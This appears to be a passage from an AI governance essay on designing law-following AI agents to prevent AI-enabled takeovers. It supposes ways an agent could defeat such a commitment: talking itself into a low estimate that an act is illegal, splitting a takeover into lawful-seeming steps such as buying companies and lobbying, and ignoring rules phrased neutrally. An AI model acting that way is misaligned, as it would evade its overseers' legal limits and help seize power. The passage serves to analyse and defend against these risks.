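The strictest kind of law-following agent would rule out illegal acts and then choose the best remaining option. Offered a 99% chance of gaining 1,000 through a coup or a certain 10 from lawful work, it would take the 10. It would do the same even if the coup were certain to succeed and no court would survive to punish the agent. Such an agent is not a pure payoff maximiser, because it doesn't weigh illegal acts against lawful ones. Ruling out illegal acts in this way is a strong form of what Carlsmith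 calls inhibition.

Developers would have to show that an agent's obedience did not depend on the wording of its instructions. Some of the purchasing agents that Okamoto and colleagues tested would fail this test, since they obeyed a plain command but often ignored the same rule in neutral wording. Dhoot and colleagues' results from character training suggest that describing an agent as law-abiding might work better than giving it a list of rules, but they tested only attitudes to risk.

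The commitment would also have to be extremely reliable. If each of 1,000 copies of an agent independently had a 99.9% chance of refusing an illegal opportunity, the chance that all refused would be only 37%. Copies of the same model may well share a flaw, and many could then fail together. A clean record on ordinary tasks would not rule out such a flaw.

Another problem is that the law is often uncertain. An agent that refused every act that had any chance of being illegal would be almost useless, so it would need a cut-off. If it refused only acts it considered at least 5% likely to be illegal, it might talk itself into an estimate of 4%. It could also divide a takeover into steps that each looked lawful, such as buying companies, lobbying officials and collecting data. Many laws also apply only to people, a gap that Slabe noted after the Hugging Face hack. A law-following agent would have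 to act as if those laws applied to it too.

The law can also change. If an agent always obeyed whoever controlled the legislature and the courts, a group that had captured them could make the rest of its takeover legal. An agent that obeyed only the laws in force when its developer trained it would ignore legitimate reforms. The developer would have to teach the agent to recognise lawful authority, which judges and soldiers have sometimes disagreed about during coups.

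Finally, this approach works only if developers build agents that follow the law, and a company or government that planned to seize power would prefer an agent that obeyed it unconditionally. A legislature might therefore have to make developers prove that an agent follows the law before they use it, even inside their own organisations. Inspectors would need to be able to test the agent's commitment to the law and have the power to stop its use.
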